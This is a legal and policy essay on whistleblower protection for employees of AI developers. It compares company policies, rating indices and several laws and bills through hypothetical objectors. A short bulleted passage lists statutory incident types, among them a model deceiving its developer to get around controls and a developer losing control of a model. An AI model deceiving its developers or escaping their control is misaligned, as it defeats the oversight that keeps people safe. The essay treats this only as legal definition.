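The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) asked frontier developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then evidence of whether the policies work. Its Publish Your Policies campaign began in July 2025 with the support of more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, grades openness on three levels. A Level 0 company discloses little more than that a policy exists. A Level 1 company publishes the whole policy, including who has enforceable rights, how investigations run and whether there is an appeal. Level 2 requires publishing results, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously and the proportion of whistleblowers who later "left". The levels do not measure quality, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a bad policy.

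AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many did not know or understand their employers' complaint procedures. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Publishing the policies would help, because employees could read them without anyone noticing. AIWI also argues that the policies contain no trade secrets, and it cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

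By January 2026 OpenAI had published a full policy and Anthropic a partial one, and no frontier developer had reached Level 2. It is unclear how much the campaign contributed. OpenAI had published its first policy before the campaign began, and told AIWI it was already revising the document when AIWI's criticisms arrived. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing without scandal or regulatory pressure, but Anthropic did so only weeks before California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel.

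AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It welcomed the separate category for safety concerns, as well as the larger role for Compliance and the resulting smaller role for the company's lawyers. OpenAI still had not offered an appeal, and it had not explained how independent Compliance is from executives or said whether anyone monitors how well the system works.

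The Future of Life Institute grades more companies on more points. It scores 29 features from 0 to 10, drawing them from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions specific to AI. It counts survey answers as evidence and gives zero where it has no information. In July 2026 the institute published these scores, the latest available:

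| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring and quality control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The other four companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, all scored 0.5 or less.

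The order of the top three means little. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy says investigators can write to an anonymous objector through its reporting line, and AIWI listed this feature as a strength of the 2024 version. Full marks for it would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints against executives, while AIWI found no commitment to a separate process when senior leaders are implicated.

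Google's score has a different weakness. It is within a tenth of a point of Anthropic's largely because Google described its internal rules favourably in a survey. OpenAI published the text of its rules, so outsiders could see the gaps. A grading system that credits unpublished rules gives companies less reason to publish them. The low marks for monitoring are more informative, because all nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their systems work. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether objectors who use these channels keep their jobs.

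A panel of seven experts separately graded the companies on governance and accountability, a category that also covers company structure and each company's record with whistleblowers. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement in the Wynn-Williams dispute. Google DeepMind's record includes an engineer's claim, before a British employment tribunal, that the company dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

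### Why handle objections inside the company?

An internal reviewer can act before a release, while an outside agency can take years and Mara has only nine days. The reviewer can also read the test logs without exposing trade secrets or details that could enable misuse, and can ask the engineers what the extra training involved. OpenAI gives this need for context as a reason to send safety concerns through normal business channels first, calling the evaluation of such concerns "a high context endeavor".

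Some evidence suggests that internal reporting helps companies too. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply attract more reports. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an advocate of internal channels argues that they catch risks early and stop small problems from becoming crises.

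One objection to these procedures is that the company judges complaints about itself. Under Anthropic's December 2025 policy, a report that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a report about that officer goes to Anthropic's president. Meta plans to send reports about AI risks to an internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These people understand the technology and have the authority to fix a problem, but they may also have approved the disputed decision or be responsible for the release date. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, warns against reporting to company lawyers in particular, because their duty is to the company.

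An objector who reports internally also reveals her identity to the employer, unless she stays anonymous. According to AIWI, 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involve people who first reported internally. This is partly because most people report internally first, as about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers did in 2021. If three-quarters of everyone who reports did the same, they would still be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest. But successful whistleblowers are not typical, and some people go to the SEC only because their employer has already punished them, so the true ratio could be much smaller.

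Reporting a concern internally first can also be legally risky. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only to their employer. AIWI advises insiders with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they report it anywhere.

A company could keep its internal review fast and still let someone else, such as independent directors or an outside technical panel, hear appeals. Google is the only developer the institute gave any marks for an appeal process, and it scored 5 out of 10. At the others, an objector who loses the internal review has no published right to appeal. She can drop the objection, keep arguing with the people who rejected it, or take it outside the company.

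## Must an objector be right, honest or merely reasonable?

A law that protected every safety objection would also protect lies, so nearly every whistleblower law limits which objections it protects. Lawmakers and courts have used four conditions: the objection is true, the objector honestly believes it, the objector has a proper motive for raising it, and a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it. Many laws combine two or more.

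Suppose four people at Mara's company object to the same release. Mara says that the March result on biological weapons no longer holds after six more weeks of training. After the release the company repeats the test and gets the March score again, so she was wrong. Owen, an engineer, sees the words "bio eval failed" in a chat channel and reports that the model has failed its weapons test, without opening the attached log, which shows that a server crashed before the test began. Ruth wants the head of evaluations removed because he got a promotion she wanted. She searches his work, finds that he gave the board a score from an older, weaker model, and reports this accurately. Colin wants the release delayed until his own project is ready, so he alters a log to make the model look dangerous.

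| Objector | Is it true? | Honestly believed? | Proper motive? | Could a reasonable person believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara: reasonable but wrong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen: honest but careless | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruth: spiteful but right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colin: knowingly false | No | No | No | No |

A law that required only that a report be true would protect only Ruth, while one that required only honesty would protect everyone except Colin. A motive test gives the oddest result, because it protects Owen, whose report was worthless, and excludes Ruth, whose report was the only correct one.

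### Requiring the objection to be true

Some Canadian case law comes close to requiring that the objector be right. Nguyen (2025), in *Whistleblower Protection Denied for Employee Who Made Unsubstantiated Claims Against Employer*, lists four criteria that an Ontario court used in 2020: the concern must be significant, it must be "more than a difference of opinion", the employee must normally have tried to resolve it internally before going public, and the concern must be "accurate". Mara's concern fails the fourth criterion. It might also fail the second, because the company could call her argument with the head of evaluations a difference of opinion between two experts.

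Nguyen applies these criteria to an airline captain whom Jazz Aviation dismissed after 29 years. In a mass email and private comments, the captain had accused the company and union officials of bribery, embezzlement and money laundering, and he argued at the hearing that he did not have to produce evidence. The arbitrator upheld the dismissal, finding that he had acted neither reasonably nor in good faith. He would have lost under a reasonable-grounds test too, so cases like his do not require a rule that objectors be right.

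An accuracy rule also makes the objector's protection depend on a result that nobody has yet. Mara has nine days before the release and no power to order a new test. If the company dismissed her, she would have to prove to a labour judge that the model was dangerous, using logs that the company holds. The judge would then have to carry out the safety review that the company had declined to do.

### Reasonable grounds in the EU Directive

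The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into national law. Article 6 protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe", when they reported, that their information about a breach was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Someone who makes a reasonable mistake about which law applies is therefore still protected.

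According to the preamble, someone who reports inaccurate information "by honest mistake" keeps the protection, and reports are judged on the information available at the time. The repeat test after the release therefore could not count against Mara. The protection also covers people who have no positive evidence but raise "reasonable concerns or suspicions", though not those who pass on "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". Owen's three words from a chat channel are close to hearsay, especially as he could have opened the log.

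The preamble states that the "motives of the reporting persons in reporting should be irrelevant", and Article 6 does not mention motive. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does. Still, a national court would struggle to justify adding a condition that the article omits and the preamble rejects.

The Directive applies a similar standard to confidentiality. A person who reveals restricted information in a report is not liable if they had reasonable grounds to believe that doing so "was necessary for revealing a breach". Mara could probably meet that standard if she attached the March log, but might not if she copied the whole test server.

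### Britain's change of 2013

Until 2013, British law protected a worker's disclosure only if the worker reasonably believed it and made it in good faith. Courts judged good faith by the worker's motive. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) cite a 2004 case, *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre*, for the rule that a disclosure probably lacked good faith if the worker made it mainly for an ulterior purpose rather than to right a wrong. The worker's claim then failed completely, even if the accusation was accurate.

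The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013) removed the words "in good faith" from the conditions for protection. Instead, a tribunal that finds the worker lacked good faith may now "reduce any award it makes to the worker by no more than 25%". Ruth would have won nothing under the old rule. If a tribunal awarded her £200,000 under the new one, it could deduct up to £50,000 for her spite, or nothing at all. A worker who makes a disclosure to outsiders, such as the press, still generally must not do so for personal gain.

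The same Act added a condition that the worker must reasonably believe the disclosure "is made in the public interest". The official *Explanatory Notes* give the example of a worker who receives the wrong holiday pay, which is a personal matter. The condition excludes private grievances based on their subject, whatever the worker's feelings. Ruth would meet it, because a misreported weapons test concerns the public however much she dislikes her rival.

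### The two-part test under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee of a listed company who reports conduct that the employee "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of certain fraud laws or of SEC rules. The leading interpretation is *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a decision by the US Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. Two employees of Parexel, which ran clinical trials for drug companies, said it had fired them after they reported falsified trial data. A judge dismissed their complaints, but the board revived them.

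The board divided reasonable belief into two parts. The employee must actually have believed that the conduct broke one of the listed laws. The belief must also be one that "a reasonable person in the same factual circumstances with the same training and experience" could hold. The employee does not have to explain to the employer why the belief is reasonable.

An objector's training can count for or against them. The board cited a case in which a court excused an employee with limited education for trusting the company's account, and remarked that a legal expert might have faced a higher standard. Owen has a weaker case than a receptionist who saw the same chat message, because he is an engineer and knows how to open a log. It is harder to say how far expertise should raise the standard when experts disagree.

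The board also abandoned an earlier rule that a report had to relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed kind of fraud. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed with the board in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014), but the objector still lost. Christian Nielsen, who managed fire engineering at AECOM, complained that a subordinate was letting fire-safety designs go out marked as approved without reviewing them. The company dismissed Nielsen in 2011. The judges assumed his account was true, but the statute required a reasonable belief that the conduct he reported was fraud. They thought one employee's unreviewed designs had too little to do with shareholders to meet that test. Nielsen also had not identified a particular fire hazard.

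An objector can be right about the facts and still lose. In 2016 Christian Ronnie, a financial analyst at Office Depot, found that the company had used two inconsistent sets of sales figures to measure whether customers of closed shops moved to nearby ones. His supervisors acknowledged "a significant difference" in writing and told him to find the cause. Less than eight weeks after his report, they dismissed him for failing to find it. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected his case in *Ronnie v. Office Depot, LLC* (published by FindLaw). The court found that he had shown an error but offered "mere speculation" that anyone meant to deceive. He had also testified that he was not accusing the company of intentionally using the wrong figures.

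Appeals courts disagree about how closely the employee's belief must match the legal definition of fraud. The Eleventh Circuit sided with the Second and Fourth Circuits, which require some sign of intent, importance, reliance or loss, over the Third and Sixth, which it considered more lenient.

These cases matter for AI because a "reasonable belief" is always a belief about something specific. Mara could be reasonable about the weapons test and still lose under Sarbanes-Oxley, because a dangerous model is not in itself fraud. She would have to connect the missing test to something the company had told its investors.

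### Honest belief on the railways

Congress required less of railway workers. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", so the worker does not have to connect the hazard to a broken law.

Cody Ziparo, a conductor at the freight company CSX, complained in 2016 that his supervisors were pressing him to falsify work records and that the pressure left crews too distracted to work safely. About a month later he left a track switch in the wrong position, and CSX dismissed him. A trial judge ruled that nobody could reasonably call his stress a safety hazard. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Ziparo v. CSX Transp., Inc.* (2021), holding that "good faith" requires only that a belief be honest, not that it be reasonable.

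Its argument was partly about the burden on the railroad. A report, "even if mistaken, imposes no meaningful costs on the railroad", because the company can ignore it, whereas a refusal to work can stop a train. The statute therefore protects a refusal only if, among other things, a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury. By the same reasoning, Mara would need only to be honest for her message to the internal reporting line to be protected, but she would need reasonable grounds for refusing to sign the release checklist. The argument is weaker if a report forces someone to act, for example if the company had to hold back a release until it had investigated.

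Ziparo's dispute also shows that much can remain unsettled even after an objection is shown to qualify. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled against him on other grounds. The Second Circuit revived it again in *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2025), more than nine years after CSX fired him. The court noted that CSX had fired only six of seventeen employees charged with similar violations, so a jury could conclude that his complaint had played a part.

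The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022) describes a similar case. A track inspector told BNSF Railway that a seat belt could stop him from jumping out of his rail-mounted truck if a train appeared. A jury found for him, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because the concern was not objectively reasonable. The appeals court held that the concern only had to be honest. Under that rule, judges don't have to decide whether a concern was reasonable, which may be attractive when the dispute is about training runs rather than seat belts. Congress went further for public transport workers by leaving out the good-faith condition for reporting a hazard.

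But an honest-belief rule causes a problem when the objector's job is to judge evidence. The Second Circuit answered that a report does not protect incompetent workers, because the employer can still discipline them for other failings. That does little to help a company when the report itself is the failing. If Owen were a tester, announcing a failed weapons test without opening the log would be bad work, and the company could hardly discipline him for it without disciplining him for the report.

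American laws on safety dangers vary. Bullock and Arnold quote a statute that covers what federal employees "reasonably believe" to be a substantial and specific danger, and an Illinois law that refers to a "good faith belief". The same warning could therefore need reasonable grounds to be protected in one job and perhaps only honesty in another.

The next table shows how these rules apply to the four objectors if each law covers the subject and each objector reported to a suitable recipient.

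| Rule | Mara | Owen | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario criteria | Unprotected | Unprotected | Doubtful, since courts may also expect good faith | Unprotected |
| EU Directive | Protected | Probably unprotected | Protected | Unprotected, and liable to a penalty |
| UK before 2013 | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| UK since 2013 | Protected | Unprotected | Protected, with up to 25% less compensation | Unprotected |
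| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected | Unprotected | Protected | Unprotected |
| US railway law | Protected | Protected | Unsettled | Unprotected |

### Why lawmakers moved away from motive

Like Britain, some US states have dropped motive as a test. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2013 Minnesota's legislature removed a judge-made requirement that a whistleblower act to expose an illegality. In 2017 Louisiana's highest court refused to consider an employee's motives under a state environmental law that protects people "acting in good faith". The role of motive is unsettled in railway law because the Second Circuit remarked in Ziparo's case in 2021 that a good-faith report cannot have "an improper purpose", although the outcome did not depend on that remark.

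The main reason to ignore motive is that it does not affect the danger being reported. The board needs to know that it received the wrong score, however resentful Ruth is. If the company could lawfully dismiss her, the next employee who found a false score and disliked the person responsible would have good reason to keep quiet.

Motive is also easy to attack. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, says that employers frequently use "mixed-motive arguments" to defeat valid claims, and recommends that statutes rule such arguments out. Ganz and Koch are advocates for whistleblowers and give no figures, but it is easy to see how this would work. By the time Mara reaches a hearing, the head of evaluations has overruled her, the company has dismissed her, and she has probably written something angry about him. The company's lawyer could then argue about that message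 instead of the test. A purpose requirement like Minnesota's could also exclude testers who report a bad result simply because reporting results is their job.

The British change may have had a more political cause. *Changes to Protection for Whistleblowers* (2013), by the law firm Clyde & Co, suggests that Parliament may have dropped the good-faith condition to calm fears that the new public-interest condition would deter whistleblowers. This is a guess, but Parliament did make the two changes together.

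A motive test has some merit, because it seems unfair to make a company keep an employee who threatens to report a real but minor fault unless she gets a promotion. But judges can consider motive without making it a condition of protection. Ruth's grudge gives her a reason to lie, so a judge may look more closely at whether she believed what she wrote. The Second Circuit similarly treats unreasonableness as evidence that the worker may not have held the belief.

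The employer's motive has also mattered less since 2024, when the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the report contributed to the penalty, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

### Sanctions for false and frivolous reports

For most people who make a bad objection, the main sanction is losing protection. The company can then dismiss them as it could any other employee, subject to ordinary employment law. The EU Directive also requires member states to provide "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties" for people who "knowingly reported or publicly disclosed false information", and compensation for anyone harmed. Colin would face both, but Owen would probably face neither because he was careless rather than dishonest.

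American law has a much smaller sanction. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows its complaints procedure from an aviation statute, which lets the Labor Department make a worker pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees if the complaint was frivolous or made in bad faith. Even that is hard for employers to obtain. The department's *SOX Digest Frivolous Complaint Sanctions* records a 2007 case in which Siemens asked for the $1,000. The judge thought the worker's claim had no merit but refused Siemens's request, because the claim was not completely frivolous and the worker, who had no lawyer, showed "a deep belief in his claims".

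The fee applies to a false claim of retaliation, not to a false safety report. Colin could forge his log, lose his job and owe nothing under this rule unless he then complained to the department. At Anthropic, $1,000 is less than 0.2 percent of the median engineer's yearly pay. Ganz and Koch would remove even this risk by letting only employees recover legal fees.

### When is it worth speaking up?

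An illustrative calculation shows how a penalty for being wrong affects someone who is unsure. All the numbers in it are invented. Let q be the objector's probability of being right, and B the value she puts on raising a true concern. Let L be her loss if the company penalises her, and r the chance of a penalty if she turns out to be wrong. She speaks when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss:

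qB > (1 − q)rL

Rearranged, this gives the lowest probability at which she will speak:

q > rL / (B + rL)

Suppose losing her job and shares would be ten times as bad for Mara as raising a true concern would be good, so L = 10B. If there is an even chance that the company penalises a mistaken objector, r is 0.5 and q must be above 5/6 (about 0.83) for her to speak. If a reasonable-grounds rule cuts r to 0.05, q must be above only one third. Mara would stay silent in the first case and speak in the second if she thought there was a 40 percent chance that the extra training changed the result.

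A company or regulator deciding whether to look into Mara's warning should use a much lower threshold. Suppose repeating the test and delaying the release would cost $10 million and, if she is right, prevent $1 billion of damage. The check is then worth doing whenever q is above 0.01. Even at a cost of $100 million, it would be worth doing whenever q is above 0.1. So over a wide range of probabilities, the company ought to want to hear from Mara, but she has good reason to say nothing. For the $10 million check, that range is 0.01 to 0.83 when r is 0.5, and 0.01 to 0.33 when r is 0.05.

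The formula assumes that nobody penalises an objector who is right, which is optimistic. If the company is equally likely to penalise her either way, she speaks only when qB exceeds rL. The required probabilities then rise:

| Chance of a penalty | Needed probability if only mistaken objectors risk it | Needed probability if all objectors risk it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | She never speaks |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
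| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the last column, she stays silent if the chance of a penalty is above 0.1, even when she is certain. A law that formally protects mistaken objectors therefore achieves little if companies can still punish correct ones by other means, such as a reorganisation.

The q in the formula is also the objector's own estimate, and careless people tend to be too sure of themselves. Owen has read "failed" and may put his chance of being right at 95 percent, so he speaks in every case in the middle column. Mara knows how uncertain the evidence is and stays silent when r is 0.5. A rule that punishes every mistake can therefore deter the careful objector but not the careless one. The reasonable-grounds test puts the risk on Owen instead, which gives him a reason to open the log before he reports. A lower r could still attract more false claims, and researchers have studied this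 possibility in experiments.

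## Which employee objections do AI laws and bills protect?

An honest and reasonable objection is protected only if a law covers the objector's job, the subject of her warning and the person she warns. California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers since January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York protects AI employees through section 740 of its Labor Law, a general whistleblower statute.

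Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The US Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025 but has not passed it.

The table compares whose objections these texts cover. The Illinois rows are based on the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which also amends the state's older Whistleblower Act. The last row is based on the Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

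| Law or bill | Covered people | Covered subjects | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe; good faith for the anonymous internal channel |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same group | The same kind of danger; breaches of the Act | The same two tests |
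| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | All employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety; breaches of any state or federal law | Good-faith belief |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; breaches of law | Reasonable belief |
| EU, AI Act with the Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, applicants, former workers | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Reasonable grounds |
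| Federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; breaches of federal law; security lapses that could let someone take advanced AI | Reasonable belief |

SB 53 and the Illinois AI law set the highest threshold for danger. Unless the employee can point to a breach, she must have reason to believe there is a catastrophic risk, which requires a high minimum of casualties or damage. Mara's warning fits because the laws list expert-level help with a biological weapon as one kind of incident. Gantt gives an example that probably does not fit, in which an employee reports that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. That could still be a "substantial and specific danger" under the federal bill, which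 sets no minimum number of victims. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have applied this phrase to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

EU law has no separate category for dangers. A worker's warning must relate to the AI Act, or she must have reasonable grounds to think it does.

### The limit to safety staff

SB 53 and the new Illinois law protect only "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly kept this definition in the enacted text. An earlier version, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), lists four kinds of incident, which match those in SB 53:

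- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Mara is a covered employee because her job is to test for one of these risks. Owen probably is not, if he is an ordinary product engineer. A lawyer who reviews the safety framework or an engineer who maintains the servers that run the tests is harder to classify, and Gantt finds it unclear which employees fit the definition. The definition does not specify whether responsibility depends on an employee's job description or on the work they actually do. If it depended on the job description, a developer could shrink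 the protected group by rewriting job descriptions.

The limit has some logic, since safety staff are more likely than others to understand a dangerous result. But other people notice dangers too, and older laws protect some of them. SB 53 forbids large developers from breaking their safety frameworks, so any employee who reports such a violation to a supervisor or a government agency can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. In California, the limit therefore matters most when a danger doesn't involve a broken rule. It matters less in Illinois, where the Whistleblower Act protects all employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

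### Two tests in one Illinois law

Section 20 of the Illinois AI law protects a covered employee from retaliation if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a danger or a breach. The same section requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which she may use if she "believes in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach. The developer must update her every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone accused in the report.

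The channel is open to more people than section 20 protects. Suppose Owen were a covered employee and sent his report of a failed weapons test through the channel without opening the log. He would be allowed to use the channel because he honestly believes the report. But if a manager worked out who wrote it and dismissed him, section 20 would not protect him, because he had no reasonable cause for his belief.

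There is a case for having one test for who may use a reporting channel and another for who is protected when they do. A channel works better if people don't have to weigh their evidence like lawyers before using it, and a company may still need to discipline a tester whose reports are careless. But employees may wrongly assume that if they are allowed to use the channel, they are also protected for using it.

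The Illinois Whistleblower Act may close this gap. It protects an employee who in good faith tells a supervisor, principal officer or board member about a danger, so Owen could be protected if one of them receives the report. A report to a compliance analyst or an outside hotline company might not count.

The new law also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. No court has interpreted the sentence yet. Because it doesn't specify a recipient, a judge could apply it to a report made to anyone, perhaps even a newspaper. A judge could also decide that "any violation" means an actual violation, which would leave employees who made an honest mistake unprotected.

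The law written for safety staff therefore has a stricter belief test than the general one. Mara's lawyer would probably want to use both.

### When giving warnings is the job

Duty speech is a warning that someone gives as part of her ordinary job. Mara's message that the March result no longer holds is duty speech, because the company pays testers to write such messages. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that people who give these warnings were "merely doing their job" and deny them whistleblower protection. They want laws to protect duty speech without extra requirements. Federal government employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, for example, must also prove that the agency acted in reprisal.

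New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 protect a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. SB 53, the Illinois AI law and the federal bill have no such wording. A court would still have good reason to protect warnings employees give as part of their job under SB 53 and the Illinois law, because those laws cover only people whose job involves safety risks. Excluding such warnings would leave little internal reporting to protect.

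A tester might report problems every week. Employers may fairly worry that if each report counted as a protected disclosure, almost any criticism of her work would come soon after one. The belief requirement limits this problem, since a routine report that a model passed its tests, or failed one unrelated to safety, reveals neither a danger nor a breach.

### Proving that the objection played a part

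Under the contributing-factor rule, the objector must show that her objection more likely than not played some part in the penalty. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same penalty without the objection. That standard has no official percentage, but it is well above "more likely than not".

Suppose a judge finds that Mara's objection influenced the manager who put her on the list of cuts, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have chosen her anyway. If Mara had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not objected, she would lose. Under the contributing-factor rule she wins, because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have chosen her anyway, and a 60 percent chance does not meet that standard.

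| Law or bill | Permitted recipients | Proof of the cause | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem | Contributing-factor rule | Court orders while the case runs; legal fees |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same, plus the state emergency management agency | No rule given | No private lawsuit; no listed fine for retaliation |
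| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Government agencies, official proceedings, supervisors, officers, board members | Employer has a defence if it acted solely on other grounds | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in fixed damages, legal costs |
| New York, section 740 | Supervisors and public bodies, normally supervisors first | Employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages in the worst cases |
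| EU, AI Act with the Directive | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions | Employer must justify the penalty once the worker shows a report and a loss | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| Federal bill | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with authority to act | Contributing-factor rule | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal and expert costs |

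The Illinois AI law provides weak remedies for retaliation. Developers risk fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones for offenses such as failing to report incidents or breaking their own frameworks, but not for retaliation. American Legal Blogger points out that only the attorney general can enforce the law, except for claims under the Whistleblower Act. An employee fired in retaliation would therefore have to sue under that older Act.

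The federal bill takes its contributing-factor rule from an aviation statute passed in 2000. It belongs to a line of industry-specific laws, including nuclear energy law, that CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces back to 1978. The bill also borrows the aviation statute's procedure, which gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. AI employees would probably have the same deadline. The bill gives them years to go to court, but only if they have first complained to the department and waited 180 days without a final decision. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could lose her claim.

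Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Mara lost her job about a month after she objected, so under that rule she would no longer need internal messages to prove the link. The EU Directive is more generous to workers because its presumption has no time limit.

The proposed presumption, however, applies when an employer "takes any action prohibited under subsection (a)", and that subsection prohibits a dismissal only if the objection caused it. Under a literal reading, Mara would have to prove retaliation before a judge could presume it. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the presumption pointless, but Congress could easily fix the wording. The proposal also does not specify how strong the employer's evidence must be to overcome the presumption.

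### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The federal bill would protect reports of an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would therefore not protect every reasonable report of a danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) welcomed the clause about failing to respond because it would protect employees who cannot name a broken law. Gitau and colleagues compare the bill with research by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, and want Congress to delete the words about the response.

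Critics argue that under the bill, an objector would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response to it was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. The bill does not define an "appropriate response", so courts might need years to settle what the term means. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the objector has no protection.

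Mara would face a double burden, but a lighter one than this suggests. The bill protects people who "reasonably" believe that they are reporting a violation, so she would need a reasonable belief, not proof, that the model was dangerous and that the company handled her warning badly. That could still be difficult, because the head of evaluations responded by explaining why he thought the March result still held. Mara would have to show that a reasonable tester could find this explanation inadequate, which means repeating in court the technical argument she lost inside the company.

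The phrase may also leave Mara's first warning unprotected. When she first speaks to her manager, the company has had no chance to respond, so a strict judge could find that there was no failure for her to report yet and protect only her second warning. Mara could answer that the company had already failed to respond by scheduling a release without a new test.

The bill's condition about the company's response has some merit. Without it, the bill would protect an employee who told a regulator about a danger the company had already found and was fixing, which could expose trade secrets for little benefit. But federal government employees have long been protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, with no condition about the response. Gitau and colleagues would copy that simpler wording, and the years of case law behind it are a good reason to do so.

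### The other changes proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to state that equity counts as back pay, so that it would be doubled too. The bill provides double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes unvested shares. The median pay for Anthropic engineers cited earlier is $557,000 a year, of which roughly $240,000 to $312,000 is cash. If a court doubled only the cash, an engineer out of work for a year would receive about $480,000 to $624,000, so the doubling would do little more than replace her lost equity.

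They would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew or declined to renew an employee's visa sponsorship because of an objection. If she made a credible case, the Department of Homeland Security would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending. She would not have to win first, which matters because a retaliation case can last longer than a visa.

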